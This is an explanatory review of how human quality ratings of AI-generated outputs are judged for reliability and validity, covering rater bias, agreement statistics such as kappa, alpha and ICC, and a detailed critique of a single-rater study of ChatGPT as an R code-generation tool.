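# Human quality ratings of AI-generated outputs: their reliability, their validity and their agreement with objective measures

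## What does a quality rating measure, and when can it be trusted?

A manual quality rating is a score that a person, the rater, gives to a piece of work by judgement, such as 4 out of 5 for a computer program's readability or 2 out of 5 for a report's completeness. The work being rated, here called the output, may be a program, a translation, a summary or a set of slides. Developers and researchers collect such ratings in large numbers to compare AI systems and to train them.

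A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but a slide deck has no such test and needs a rater. For OpenAI's GDPval, a collection of work tasks from 44 occupations, experts from each occupation compared finished pieces of work without being told who had made them (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts often weighed structure, style, format and appearance as well as correctness. The team also trained an automatic grader but still recommends human grading. The grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

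In other cases, someone wants to know people's opinions themselves, and asking people is the direct way to find out. The French government's website Compar:IA shows visitors two answers from unnamed AI models and asks which they prefer. As Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) point out in *What Wins a Vote?*, the resulting ranking measures preference and does not directly measure accuracy.

Rating by hand is slow, and many researchers skip it. In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) reviewed 82 papers on translation models from a 2025 conference and found no human evaluation in 55 of them.

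### Four ways to score one summary

Suppose a newspaper reports that a city will close its main bridge for six weeks and run a free ferry in the meantime. An AI system summarises the article in two smooth sentences, but leaves out the ferry and gives the closure as six months.

Raters can score an output one attribute at a time, often from 1 to 5. For news summaries, OpenAI used a 1-to-7 scale with a rubric, which is a set of written criteria for the scores. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) reprint the rubric in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*. Under it, the bridge summary earns 7 for coherence because it is perfectly clear. It earns 4 for accuracy because it contradicts the article on something substantial, and about 4 for coverage if the rater thinks readers need to know about the ferry.

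A single overall score is quicker, but it hides more about what the rater valued. The same summary might get 4 out of 5 from a reader who enjoys clean prose and 2 from a reader who checked it against the article. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of paid online raters to score outputs from 1 to 5 overall, by whatever criteria the raters thought important. They asked a separate group to mark whether the same outputs contained each of ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misreadings of the source lowered it much less. An overall score of 4 is therefore weak evidence that the summary is right about the closure lasting six months.

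The rater can also compare the summary side by side with another and pick the better one. People find this easy, but it shows only which summary the rater preferred, and both could be bad.

Translation researchers often have raters mark errors instead. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes the MQM format, in which the rater highlights each faulty passage and gives it a category and a severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score. In the ESA format, the rater marks the passages without categorising them, then uses the marks as a guide in choosing a score from 0 to 100. If a formula deducts five points for a major error and one for a minor one, the bridge summary loses five for "six months" and either one or five for the missing ferry. The score still depends on judgement, because the rater has to decide how serious the omission is.

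### Reliability and validity

Ratings in all of these formats can be judged on their reliability ("can it be repeated?") and their validity ("is it right?"). *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) takes these two questions from earlier work in social science. Ratings are reliable if repeated ratings of the same output give the same score, whether the repeats come from different raters (inter-rater agreement, which can be measured with several statistical coefficients) or from one rater on two occasions (intra-rater consistency). They are valid to the extent that they reflect the quality they are supposed to measure.

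Jacobs and Wallach use a person's height to explain the two kinds of error. Repeated measurements with a decent ruler contain random error, or noise. They scatter on both sides of the true height, so their average gets closer to it as measurements accumulate. Heights on dating profiles contain systematic error. Men and women both overstate their height, men more often and by more, and collecting more profiles does not correct this. Systematic error that comes from the person scoring is called rater bias, a shift in a rater's scores that the quality of the output does not explain.

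Unlike height, "readability" and "completeness" have no settled meaning. Wallach, Desai and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that evaluators of AI systems have to define such abstract ideas explicitly before they choose an instrument for measuring them. For example, a programmer who will maintain a piece of code for years and a student who wants to follow it once can give it different readability scores without either of them making a mistake. The validity of a rating therefore depends on how the quality is defined and how the rating will be used, and Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree.

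### A score in three parts

A very simple model is enough to see most of what can go wrong:

score = quality as defined + the rater's leaning + noise

In an example without noise, one summary has a quality of 5 and another has a quality of 4 on a seven-point scale, under the agreed definition. A lenient rater adds one point to every score, and a severe rater subtracts one.

| Rater | Summary A (quality 5) | Summary B (quality 4) |
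|---|---|---|
| Lenient (+1) | 6 | 5 |
| Severe (−1) | 4 | 3 |

Neither rater gives the correct scores, but both rate A one point higher than B. As long as both raters score both summaries, the ranking is correct. If the severe rater scores only A and the lenient rater scores only B, A gets a 4 and B gets a 5, so the ranking is wrong.

Averaging independent ratings reduces noise but not bias. If scores vary by about one point from one rating to the next, the average of four ratings varies by about half a point, and the average of sixteen by about a quarter. But if a severe rater tends to score one point too low, that rater's average will still be about one point too low after a hundred ratings.

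Leanings in real studies can be larger than this. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), by Huang, Yu and colleagues, four people scored the creativity of product ideas from 148 teams, most of which had used a language model. The harshest rater's average score was 3.05 and the most generous rater's was 5.36, though both were industry experts. After allowing for the task and the teams' access to AI, the researchers attributed about 54% of the remaining variation in scores to differences between raters and about 15% to differences between teams and proposals. The other 31% or so mixes passing noise with lasting taste, which can't be separated because each rater scored each proposal only once.

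In this study, every rater scored every team, so differences in severity cancel out when the teams are compared, as they do in the table above. The raters' rankings still matched only loosely, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.55 (1 would mean that two raters' scores rise and fall together perfectly, 0 that they are unrelated). The 15% reflects only what the raters had in common, including any bias shared by all four.

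Having every rater score every output is too expensive for many projects. In the OpenAI summary data, many summaries had scores from only one rater. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish estimated how severe each of the 15 raters was and how much each favored the middle of the scale, then adjusted the scores for both. In the raw averages, a model called T5 led the other AI systems. After the adjustment, two systems trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. The new order is tentative because they fitted the correction separately for each system, which makes the corrected values hard to compare across systems, and they call the work a proof of concept. Still, it is the same kind of reversal that the severe and lenient raters produce in the small example.

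### How a reliable rater can be wrong

A rater's leaning can also depend on the output. For example, a rater asked to score accuracy from 1 to 5 might give 5 to anything with headings and bullet points and 2 to anything in plain paragraphs. The bridge summary, with its bullet points and false "six months", would get 5, while a correct summary in plain prose would get 2. If the rater gave the same scores a month later, intra-rater consistency would be perfect, and if a second rater had the same habit, inter-rater agreement would be perfect too. Yet the scores would contain no information about accuracy. Having both raters score every output would not help, because this leaning raises the scores of some outputs and lowers others, so it does not cancel when outputs are compared.

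No real rater is this extreme, and it is hard to say how common the milder version is. Zilinskas and colleagues analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA. An answer with one standard deviation more bold type than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for which models wrote the answers and for other formatting. Adjusting for length and language as well reduced this to 11%. *RSI Arena* (2026), which also collected votes between pairs of answers, reports that the longer answer won 72% of the time. Neither result proves bias, because longer answers may be more complete and careful models may use more bold type. In a small check in *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of texts, one formatted and the other in plain prose, and showed no clear preference. They chose the formatted text 57% of the time, which is within the range expected by chance.

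Whether headings should raise a quality rating also depends on how quality is defined, since they may make an output more readable but never make it more accurate.

The evidence on tone is better, because Hosking and colleagues checked the raters' judgments against their own. They instructed models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then carefully checked a sample of the answers for errors themselves. The paid raters missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them when the answer sounded confident. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks are not a perfect standard. Still, a bias that most raters share is the most troublesome kind, because a second rater will tend to repeat it.

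### What it means to agree with an objective measure

One way to catch a shared leaning is to compare ratings with something that does not depend on anyone's impression. An objective measure is a quantity that a researcher can record without asking for an opinion. For work with AI tools the usual ones are

- the number of attempts, where one attempt is a cycle of prompting the model and inspecting what it returns;
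- completion time, which runs from the start of a task until the user accepts a result or gives up;
- the number of errors;
- the number of tests passed.

A measure is called objective because of how it is obtained, which does not guarantee that it measures quality. *Current practice in measuring usability* (Hornbæk, 2006) reviewed 180 studies of how well people can use computer systems. Of the studies that timed users, most treated longer times as worse, but a handful treated them as a sign of engagement.

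People who report that ratings "agree" with an objective measure may mean any of three things. One is that both rank AI systems in the same order. Suppose three systems each write twenty programs. Raters give the systems average scores of 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0, and the programs pass 60%, 70% and 80% of their tests. That shared ranking may be all a buyer needs to choose between the systems.

A programmer deciding which of today's programs to double-check needs ratings that correlate with test results across single outputs, so that among one system's programs, those with higher scores pass more tests. That correlation can be close to zero even when the ratings rank systems perfectly, because averaging each system's scores over twenty programs removes noise that swamps the individual scores. Statisticians call the unit being compared, here single outputs or system averages, the level of aggregation,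 and it is worth checking whenever a study reports a correlation. *RSI Arena* reports a correlation of 0.73 between benchmark progress and human ratings across ten models. With only ten points, anything below about 0.65 could be chance, and the figure doesn't show whether people's votes identify the better of two particular answers.

In the most demanding sense, a rating can be trusted only if it estimates size correctly. Correlation can't establish this, because it ignores a constant bias and can be high even when every score is far off. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) gives a clear example, although it compares two sets of marks rather than marks with an objective measure. AI models graded student projects that teaching assistants had already marked, on criteria worth 100 points. Marks from the model Opus 5.5 had the highest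 correlation with the assistants' marks of the seven graders, at 0.74, but were on average 41 points too low. Marks from Haiku 4.5 were only about 6 points too low on average, partly because some that were too high offset others that were too low. Ignoring direction, its marks were off by 14 points on average, far less than Opus 5.5's 41, but their correlation with the assistants' marks was only 0.46, the lowest of the seven. The AI graders had a slightly different rubric and no report from running the students' code, which may explain part of the gap. Opus 5.5 would be the better grader for ranking students, but using its marks to decide who passes would cause problems.

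### Rating the output and rating the experience

People who use an AI tool also rate things other than its output. A programmer can score a piece of code for readability, and can also say how pleasant the session was or how much faster the tool made the work. Anyone can score the code later, but only the user can report on the session. The natural way to check whether the tool made the work faster is to time it rather than inspect the code.

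In his review, Hornbæk separates questions about the quality of an outcome, such as "How do you judge the quality of the task outcome?", from questions about perceived speed, such as "With which interface did you think you were faster?" Perceived speed can differ from actual speed. In one experiment he describes, by Tractinsky and Meyer, every menu task lasted exactly twelve seconds, but people still felt that some menu designs took longer than others. More than half of the 180 studies in the review timed their users, but only this one asked directly how long the time had felt.

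Researchers sometimes confuse the two kinds of rating. Hornbæk gives the example of a study that asked people how well they felt able to learn the features of a customisable version of Microsoft Word. But the paper's abstract reported that participants "were better able to learn" with the new design.

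## What did a study comparing ratings with attempts and completion time find?

Miah and Zhu (2024), in *Evaluation of ChatGPT Usability as A Code Generation Tool*, had one person use ChatGPT to write a hundred small programs. They recorded the number of attempts and the completion time for each program and had the same person rate the results. They argued that the ratings could be trusted because they were consistent with the other two measures. The study is small and its results for ChatGPT are out of date, but its argument is worth checking because anyone with a set of ratings could make it.

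Miah and Zhu wanted a test that resembled ordinary use. Most tests of AI-written code mark each program right or wrong, even though a slightly wrong program may be useful to a programmer because it is easy to fix. Many also collect several answers to one fixed prompt and check whether any of them works, whereas people at work usually reword the prompt until they get something they like or give up.

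### One student, a hundred tasks

Miah and Zhu collected 351 exercises, with answers, from six textbooks on R, a programming language for statistics. They labelled each exercise easy, medium or hard, and drew five sets of 20 at random. An easy exercise needs little more than a call to an existing function, a medium one takes about ten lines of code, and a hard one needs more complex data structures and algorithms. A master's student in data analytics who had never used ChatGPT worked through the five sets in order.

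For each task, the student wrote a prompt and checked the program that ChatGPT returned. If it wasn't good enough, the student tried again, up to ten attempts. A program was good enough if it was correct when compared with the textbook's answer, or so close that a small edit would fix it. Miah and Zhu asked the student to use as few attempts as possible.

The student then scored the final program, together with ChatGPT's explanation of it, on eight attributes. Each score from 1 to 5 had a written definition.

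| Attribute | What the student judged | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the code gives the right output when run alongside the textbook's answer | 4.42 |
| Completeness | Whether the code does everything the question asks for | 4.88 |
| Structuredness | How well organised and formatted the code is | 4.80 |
| Conciseness | How free the code is of redundancy, usually by comparing its number of lines with the textbook's answer | 3.80 |
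| Logic clarity | Whether the steps are sound and in a clear order | 4.79 |
| Parameter coverage | Whether the code correctly uses the names, values and functions given in the question | 4.84 |
| Readability | How easily a person can read and understand the code and its explanation | 4.82 |
| Depth of explanation | How fully the accompanying text explains the code and the reasons behind it | 4.86 |

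ChatGPT completed 72 of the 100 tasks in one attempt, 14 in two and 6 in three. The other eight took 43 attempts between them, which raised the average to 1.61 attempts per task. Completion times were also skewed, with a median of 31.5 seconds but an average of 47.02, because a few tasks took minutes and one took nearly eight.

The ratings averaged 37.21 out of a possible 40 per task, or 4.65 per attribute. Conciseness was clearly the weakest. The type of code made little difference: of the six types, visualisation had the lowest average total, at 36.43, and the best type averaged 38.08. (These figures sometimes appear wrongly elsewhere. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2025), in *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code*, give 3.8, the conciseness score, as the score for usability as a whole, and 42 seconds as the average time.)

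Difficulty mattered more. The task counts in this table are the ones that fit the published averages.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Average total score (median) | Average attempts (median) | Average seconds (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 37 | 38.70 (39) | 1.16 (1) | 29.35 (20) |
| Medium | 42 | 37.21 (38) | 1.71 (1) | 47.69 (32) |
| Hard | 21 | 34.57 (36) | 2.19 (2) | 76.81 (56) |

As the tasks got harder, the ratings and the average for each of the eight attributes fell, while the number of attempts and the completion time rose.

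These findings don't describe current models. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, gave two newer models 40 statistical tasks in R and two other languages. The models succeeded 79% of the time when they only wrote the code, and 97% when they could also run and revise it. When a model can run and revise its own code, it makes most of the attempts itself, so a count of the user's prompts would miss them.

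### Why Miah and Zhu trust the ratings

Miah and Zhu accept that a rating depends on the rater's knowledge, experience and ability, but argue that clear definitions, applied consistently, keep this influence small. They add that the ratings are consistent with the number of attempts and the completion time, which they treat as objective, and conclude that the results "should be trustworthy".

The definitions are clearer for some attributes than for others. For conciseness, a 5 requires about as many lines as the textbook's answer, which two people could check and agree on. For completeness, a 3 allows "some minor omissions" and a 4 allows "a small number of omissions". If ChatGPT draws the right graph but omits the title and one axis label, either score seems defensible. The definition of a 5 for accuracy also requires a clear and comprehensive response, so it overlaps with other attributes.

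Miah and Zhu report no second rater and no repeat scoring by the student, so it is unknown whether the student applied the definitions consistently. Their argument therefore depends mostly on the comparison with attempts and time.

### The same student is behind all three measures

Attempts and completion time are not an independent check on this student's ratings. The student ended each task by deciding that the program was good enough, and that decision determined both the number of attempts and the completion time. The student then rated the program they had just accepted.

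Suppose ChatGPT writes a function that works on the exercise's data but would fail on any table with missing values. An experienced R programmer might notice and ask for a fix, which takes a second attempt and another minute. A beginner might accept the first version after 20 seconds and give it a 5 for accuracy. The beginner's high rating, single attempt and short time agree only because the beginner missed the fault.

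The student had the textbook's answer to compare with, which makes some errors easy to spot but also makes the test less like real work, where people don't usually have a correct answer. Miah and Zhu list this difference from real work as a threat to their results and say that a more rigorous rule for accepting a program would be hard to write. A review that Zhu co-wrote the same year, *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation* (2024), says that the attempts measure is difficult to use in large experiments because it relies heavily on manual assessment and subjective judgement.

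The attempts could also have influenced the ratings, because students knew how the task had gone when they scored the result. A student who had spent five minutes on repeated attempts with ChatGPT might have given a lower score out of irritation or a higher one out of relief.

A more basic problem is that comparing ratings with attempts and time can't detect whether a rater's knowledge and experience made them harsher or more lenient overall. If the student had scored every attribute one point lower, each total would have dropped by eight points, but the three measures would have looked just as consistent. Raters can easily differ by this much, as they did in Huang and colleagues' study of product ideas.

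### Attempts and time overlap

Miah and Zhu cite two objective measures in support of the ratings, number of attempts and completion time, but these overlap because tasks with more attempts nearly always take longer. Based on the averages in the table, an attempt took about 25 seconds on easy tasks, 28 on medium and 35 on hard. If attempts on hard tasks had been as quick as those on easy tasks, a hard task would have taken about 55 seconds instead of 77. By this rough estimate, more than half of the increase in time from easy to hard comes from making more attempts.

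The rest of the increase adds information, but it may not be information about quality, because longer programs take longer to generate and read even when they are perfect.

The shortest completion time recorded in the study is one second, on a hard task. Nobody can write a prompt, wait for an answer and check the code that quickly, so either the entry is a mistake or the timing sometimes covered only part of the work.

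### What difficulty can do by itself

A hard task is likely to take more attempts, take more time and end in a worse program. The three measures will then line up across difficulty levels even if the ratings are no help in telling apart two programs of the same difficulty. Here is an invented example with four tasks:

| Task | Difficulty | Attempts | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Easy | 1 | 37 |
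| B | Easy | 2 | 39 |
| C | Hard | 3 | 33 |
| D | Hard | 4 | 35 |

The easy tasks average 1.5 attempts and a rating of 38 points, and the hard ones average 3.5 attempts and 34 points. In these averages, more attempts go with lower ratings, as in the real study. But within each level, the task with more attempts has the higher rating.

This could easily happen, because the student rated only the final program, and another round of prompting may fix a fault or tidy up the code before the rating. A fussy user could therefore make more attempts and end up with better programs. The number of attempts reflects how hard it was to get a result rather than how good the result was, so it could diverge from the ratings even if the student rated every program perfectly.

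Miah and Zhu compare averages for groups of tasks. They do not report whether ratings correlate with attempts or time across individual tasks, and averages can correlate much more strongly than individual results do. The three difficulty levels can also be ordered in only six ways, so ratings unrelated to attempts would still produce the expected order one time in six.

One task also has a large effect on the averages. A hard task received 8 out of 40, the lowest possible total, and a hard task, probably the same one, reached the limit of ten attempts. Without it, the hard tasks would average 35.9 points and 1.8 attempts, compared with 37.2 points and 1.7 attempts for the medium tasks, so the difference in attempts almost disappears. The medians are less sensitive to a single bad result and still show hard tasks doing worse on all three measures, so the overall pattern probably isn't an accident.

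The ratings fell as difficulty rose, as accurate ratings should if harder tasks lead to worse programs. But they would also fall if the student expected less from ChatGPT on hard tasks, or if a beginner found long programs confusing and marked them down for readability. The difficulty labels also came from human judgement. The paper's example of a hard task asks for a list and an ordered variable, and the textbook's answer is five lines long.

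### Most of the scores are fives

On six of the eight attributes, the averages are so high that at least 79 of the 100 outputs must have received a 5. Because of this ceiling effect, if two programs both get 5 for readability, the score can't show which is easier to read. The number of attempts has the same problem at the other end of the scale, because 72 tasks share the lowest possible value.

The test's design made high scores likely. The student kept prompting until the program was acceptable and only then rated it, so nearly all ratings went to programs the student already liked.

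The outputs lost only 279 of 4,000 possible points, with 120 lost for conciseness, 58 for accuracy and 101 for the other six attributes combined. The student had the firmest evidence for conciseness and accuracy, which could be checked against the textbook's line count and the output from running the code. The student had to judge qualities such as logic clarity and readability by reading.

ChatGPT's programs may really have been readable and well organised, but sometimes wrong and often too long. It is also possible that the student gave a 5 whenever nothing looked obviously wrong, and found fault mainly where there was something to compare against. A second rater with more experience of R could have helped to tell which explanation was right. Without one, the 4.82 for readability may reflect the student's way of rating as much as the quality of the code.

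### Did practice change the results?

A hundred tasks is a lot of practice for a beginner. If the student got better at prompting during the study, attempts and completion times would have fallen while the programs improved. The student's standards might also have shifted. Either change could make the three measures agree more or less closely, regardless of how good the ratings were.

Miah and Zhu compared the five sets of 20 tasks in the order the student did them to see whether results improved. They found no statistically significant improvement in the ratings, and the average attempts and times didn't improve either. Because the random draw made some sets harder than others, they also adjusted the ratings for each set's average difficulty, counting easy tasks as 1, medium as 2 and hard as 3. They still saw no improvement, nor did they see any when they looked at easy, medium and hard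 tasks separately.

This makes it somewhat less likely that practice produced the agreement between the measures. But the test could easily have missed a modest change, because each set has only 20 tasks and the many first-attempt successes and scores of 5 left little room to improve. The ratings could also have stayed steady if the student learned to get better programs from ChatGPT but became a stricter judge of them at the same time.

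Miah and Zhu conclude more broadly that people find it hard to get better at using ChatGPT for code through experience. *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation* repeats this as a finding about "users". The conclusion is based on one student, who got no training or feedback beyond the tasks themselves.

### What the agreement does support

The ratings are probably more than noise. If the student had scored carelessly, the averages on all eight attributes would be unlikely to fall from easy to medium and again from medium to hard. Miah and Zhu also point out that, because of this pattern, the three levels rank the same however the attributes are weighted. Someone who cares only about accuracy and someone who cares mostly about readability would both conclude that ChatGPT did worse on harder tasks.

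Using a single rater does little harm to that comparison, since any constant harshness cancels out. But it does matter if someone treats 4.65 as ChatGPT's true score, or compares it with a score that another person gave to another tool.

The agreement also gives little reason to trust the rating of any single program. The student's records contain the ratings, attempts and time for every task, so Miah and Zhu could have calculated the correlations within each difficulty level. Those correlations would still have depended on the student's decisions about when to stop, and any link with attempts would have depended heavily on the 28 tasks that took more than one attempt. In their later work, Paul and colleagues call manual evaluation valuable but "labour-intensive and error-prone", and instead use software to count code smells (warning signs of poor design).

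## How closely do raters agree with each other and with themselves?

A single student rated the programs in Miah and Zhu's study and gave many fives. We don't know whether a second person would have scored them similarly, or whether the student would have given the same scores a month later. Researchers use the same few statistics to measure both kinds of agreement. The choice of statistic matters because the same scores can look excellent by one and worthless by another.

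### Agreement and luck

The simplest statistic is raw agreement, the share of outputs to which two raters give the same score, but it includes matches that occur by chance. Two people who accept or reject programs by tossing a coin will agree half the time, and two people who accept nearly everything will agree far more often, even if neither has read the code.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

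Chance agreement is how often the raters would match if each accepted as many outputs as they actually did but picked them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

Suppose two raters each judge the same 100 AI-written programs:

| | Rater 2 accepts | Rater 2 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 accepts | 90 | 5 |
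| Rater 1 rejects | 5 | 0 |

Raw agreement is 90%. But each rater accepts 95 of the 100 programs, so by chance both would accept 90.25% of the programs (0.95 × 0.95) and both would reject 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). Chance agreement is therefore 90.5%, and kappa is (0.900 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. If each rater had instead accepted half the programs, with 45 accepted by both and 45 rejected by both, raw agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80.

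The two raters may well be right about the 90 programs they both accepted. But their ratings don't help someone find the bad programs, because each rater accepted every program the other rejected. When nearly all outputs score well, raw agreement is almost certain to be high, and most of the evidence on whether raters can tell good from bad comes from the few outputs that score badly. Having so few low scores also makes kappa unstable. If the raters had still rejected five programs each but had both rejected two of the same ones, kappa would be 0.37. With three in common, it would be 0.58.

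Two raters would often agree by chance on scores like Miah and Zhu's, because most of the scores were fives. If each rater picked 85 of 100 programs at random and gave them a 5, about 72 programs would get a 5 from both.

The same thing happens in real data. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), three people labelled texts from earlier social science studies. In four of those studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. Raw agreement was above 85% in all four, but Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was below 0.45.

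In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), evaluators compared AI agents' work on freelance projects with a professional's work and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. But the best agent in the study succeeded on only 2.5% of projects, and two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% would agree about 95% of the time. The agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that the verdicts are right. They probably are, because two of the researchers rechecked work from 50 random projects and found no wrongful rejections, and the team audited every acceptance.

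Some researchers use an adjusted kappa that, for a yes-or-no judgement, always sets chance agreement at 50%. This makes it equal to twice the raw agreement minus one, so it adds no information to the raw percentage. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts annotating the work of AI agents had 92.6% raw agreement and an adjusted kappa of 0.853. The raters in the table above would have an adjusted kappa of 0.80 instead of −0.05.

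### Coefficients for scales and for larger groups

Ordinary kappa counts ratings of 4 and 5 as a full disagreement, the same as ratings of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements more weight. With linear weights, a four-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap, and with quadratic weights it counts sixteen times as much.

Both forms of kappa are for two raters. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, for categories or scales, and when some ratings are missing. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025) prefers alpha to percentages and Cohen's kappa partly because it can handle missing ratings.

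The intraclass correlation (ICC), which is used for numerical scores, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the outputs rather than from differences between raters and noise. It has several versions, which can give very different results. For the lenient rater who gave two summaries a 6 and a 5 and the severe rater who gave them a 4 and a 3, the consistency version is 1 because it ignores constant differences in severity. The absolute agreement version includes those differences and is only 0.2. Consistency is enough for ranking outputs that everyone has rated. Absolute agreement matters if different people rate different outputs, or if someone will use the score itself, for example by comparing it with a pass mark.

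| Measure | When it suits | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | A first look, next to another measure | Includes lucky matches |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, unordered categories | Unstable when nearly all outputs get the same verdict |
| Weighted kappa | Two raters, an ordered scale such as 1 to 5 | Depends on the choice of weights |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, missing ratings | As unstable as kappa when scores crowd together |
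| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores, especially if they will be averaged | Versions differ on severity and on averaging |

Chance-corrected coefficients and the ICC depend on how much the outputs differ in quality. Suppose a rater's scores typically miss the true quality by one point. If the standard deviation of true quality across the outputs is about two points, the ICC is 0.8. If it is only half a point, the ICC falls to 0.2, although the rater's errors are the same size. A low coefficient can therefore mean poor rating or very similar outputs, so it's risky to compare coefficients from studies of different material.

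### What averaging does

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much averaging several people's scores improves reliability:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of a single rater and k is the number of raters. With r = 0.5 and three raters, the result is 1.5 / 2, or 0.75. A single-rater reliability of 0.5 means that half of the variance in scores is noise and half comes from differences between outputs. Averaging three independent scores cuts the noise variance to a third and leaves the variance between outputs unchanged. Differences between outputs then account for three times as much variance as noise does, or 75% of the total.

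Each additional rater improves reliability by less than the one before. If a single rater's reliability is 0.5, a second rater raises it to 0.67 and a third to 0.75, but reaching 0.90 takes nine raters.

*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example. Five AI models read interviews with mathematics teachers and wrote one-sentence interpretations of what the speaker meant. Four trained raters scored 60 of these sentences from 1 to 5 for accuracy, nuance and coherence, with three raters scoring each sentence. The ICC for a single rater was 0.545 for accuracy and 0.492 for both nuance and coherence. For the average of three raters, it rose to 0.782 for accuracy and 0.744 for the other two, as the formula predicts. Han and colleagues described the reliability of single ratings as modest and that of the averages as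 acceptable, and used the averages.

The reported ICC may slightly overstate the reliability of the raters' averages, because it ignores differences in how severely raters score. Ignoring those differences is safe only when the same people rate every sentence, and here the group of three raters changed from sentence to sentence.

A reliability coefficient can describe a single rater or the average of several, so readers have to check which one is reported. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 AI responses, and the ICC for their average was 0.996. The individual raters also agreed closely, with a mean correlation of 0.967 between pairs, which is unusually high for judgements of text. But the average of nine raters could have an ICC of 0.90 even if the reliability of a single rater were 0.5.

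The formula also assumes that raters make independent errors. If they share a bias, such as trust in a confident tone, the coefficient counts the effect of that bias as a real difference between outputs.

### How much raters agree in practice

Recent levels of agreement between raters on AI-written material about code range from poor to very good. In *Issue-Oriented Agent-Based Framework for Automated Review Comment Generation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experienced Java developers score AI-written comments on proposed code changes from 1 to 5 for readability, accuracy and fit to the type of problem. The developers didn't know which of five systems had written each comment. On 100 samples that both developers scored, Cohen's kappa was 0.74. The systems' average readability scores ran from 1.3 to 3.8, and such a wide range makes it easier to agree. The paper also gives a single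 kappa for all three qualities, which could hide large differences in agreement between them.

Raters often agree more on some criteria than on others. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), three experts rated AI answers to questions about collections of code. Alpha was between 0.82 and 0.84 for correctness, completeness, relevance and reasoning, but only 0.32 for clarity. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), people judging code summaries also agreed most about content. Their alpha for whether a summary covered the code adequately was 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python, compared with 0.58 and 0.57 for conciseness and 0.62 and 0.56 for fluency.

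In a study of open-ended text, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), raters agreed more about form than about meaning. Eight people judged how similar pairs of AI responses were, with three people rating each of 90 pairs from 1 to 5. They were judging similarity rather than quality, but the problem of agreement is the same. Alpha was 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Raters can see bulleted lists and differences in length at a glance, but deciding whether two essays make the same point takes interpretation. Raters may agree when they can point to something definite, such as a wrong answer or a list. The experts' alpha for clarity could also be low because most of the answers were about equally clear.

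Physicians disagree a good deal about AI answers to health questions. For OpenAI's HealthBench, they judged whether an answer met a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians. Exactly two physicians judged almost every case, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since they answered yes 77% of the time, they would have agreed on about 65% of cases by chance, which puts kappa very roughly between 0.35 and 0.4. The paper also cites a study in which clinicians' scores of AI answers on a graded scale had an ICC of 0.43.

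Consistent differences in leniency between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench verdicts. Another 15.8% came from the criteria, some of which are easier to meet than others, and the remaining 81.8% was particular to the case. Differences between raters explained much more of the variation in Huang and colleagues' creativity scores, about 54%. A yes-or-no question about a specific criterion may leave less room for leniency than a scale for creativity.

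The best-known figure for professional work products is the 71% agreement between experts in OpenAI's GDPval. Three experts compared each AI output with a human professional's work on the same task, across 220 tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues gave half credit when one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner. This gives the observed agreement used in a linearly weighted kappa, but they did not correct it for chance. They say kappa and alpha are less directly applicable to ordered scores, though both coefficients have versions for such scores. Chance agreement under their scoring is at least 50%, so the corrected figure would be about 0.42 at most.

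In the same study, experts agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's and less likely to be preferred. Some of that agreement is probably real, and some probably arose by chance because most verdicts went the same way. As models approach the level of professionals, raw agreement between experts is likely to fall, even if the experts are just as careful.

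### Would the same rater give the same score again?

Raters who score the same output differently each time can't agree reliably with other raters. Researchers can test this consistency directly by showing raters the same outputs again after a delay, but few studies do this. In *Personalized Code Readability Assessment*, Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025) instead looked for inconsistency in existing data.

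Vitale and colleagues used two sets of readability scores from 1 to 5 for short pieces of Java code. In one, 120 people, mainly computer science students, had each scored 100 pieces. In the other, nine students had each scored 200. From each set, the researchers drew 384 random pairs of different pieces that the same person had scored. Two researchers then independently judged whether anything in the code could explain the person's two scores, and a third settled their disagreements. They accepted any rational explanation, even one they disagreed with, so a preference for less descriptive names, for example, counted as consistent.

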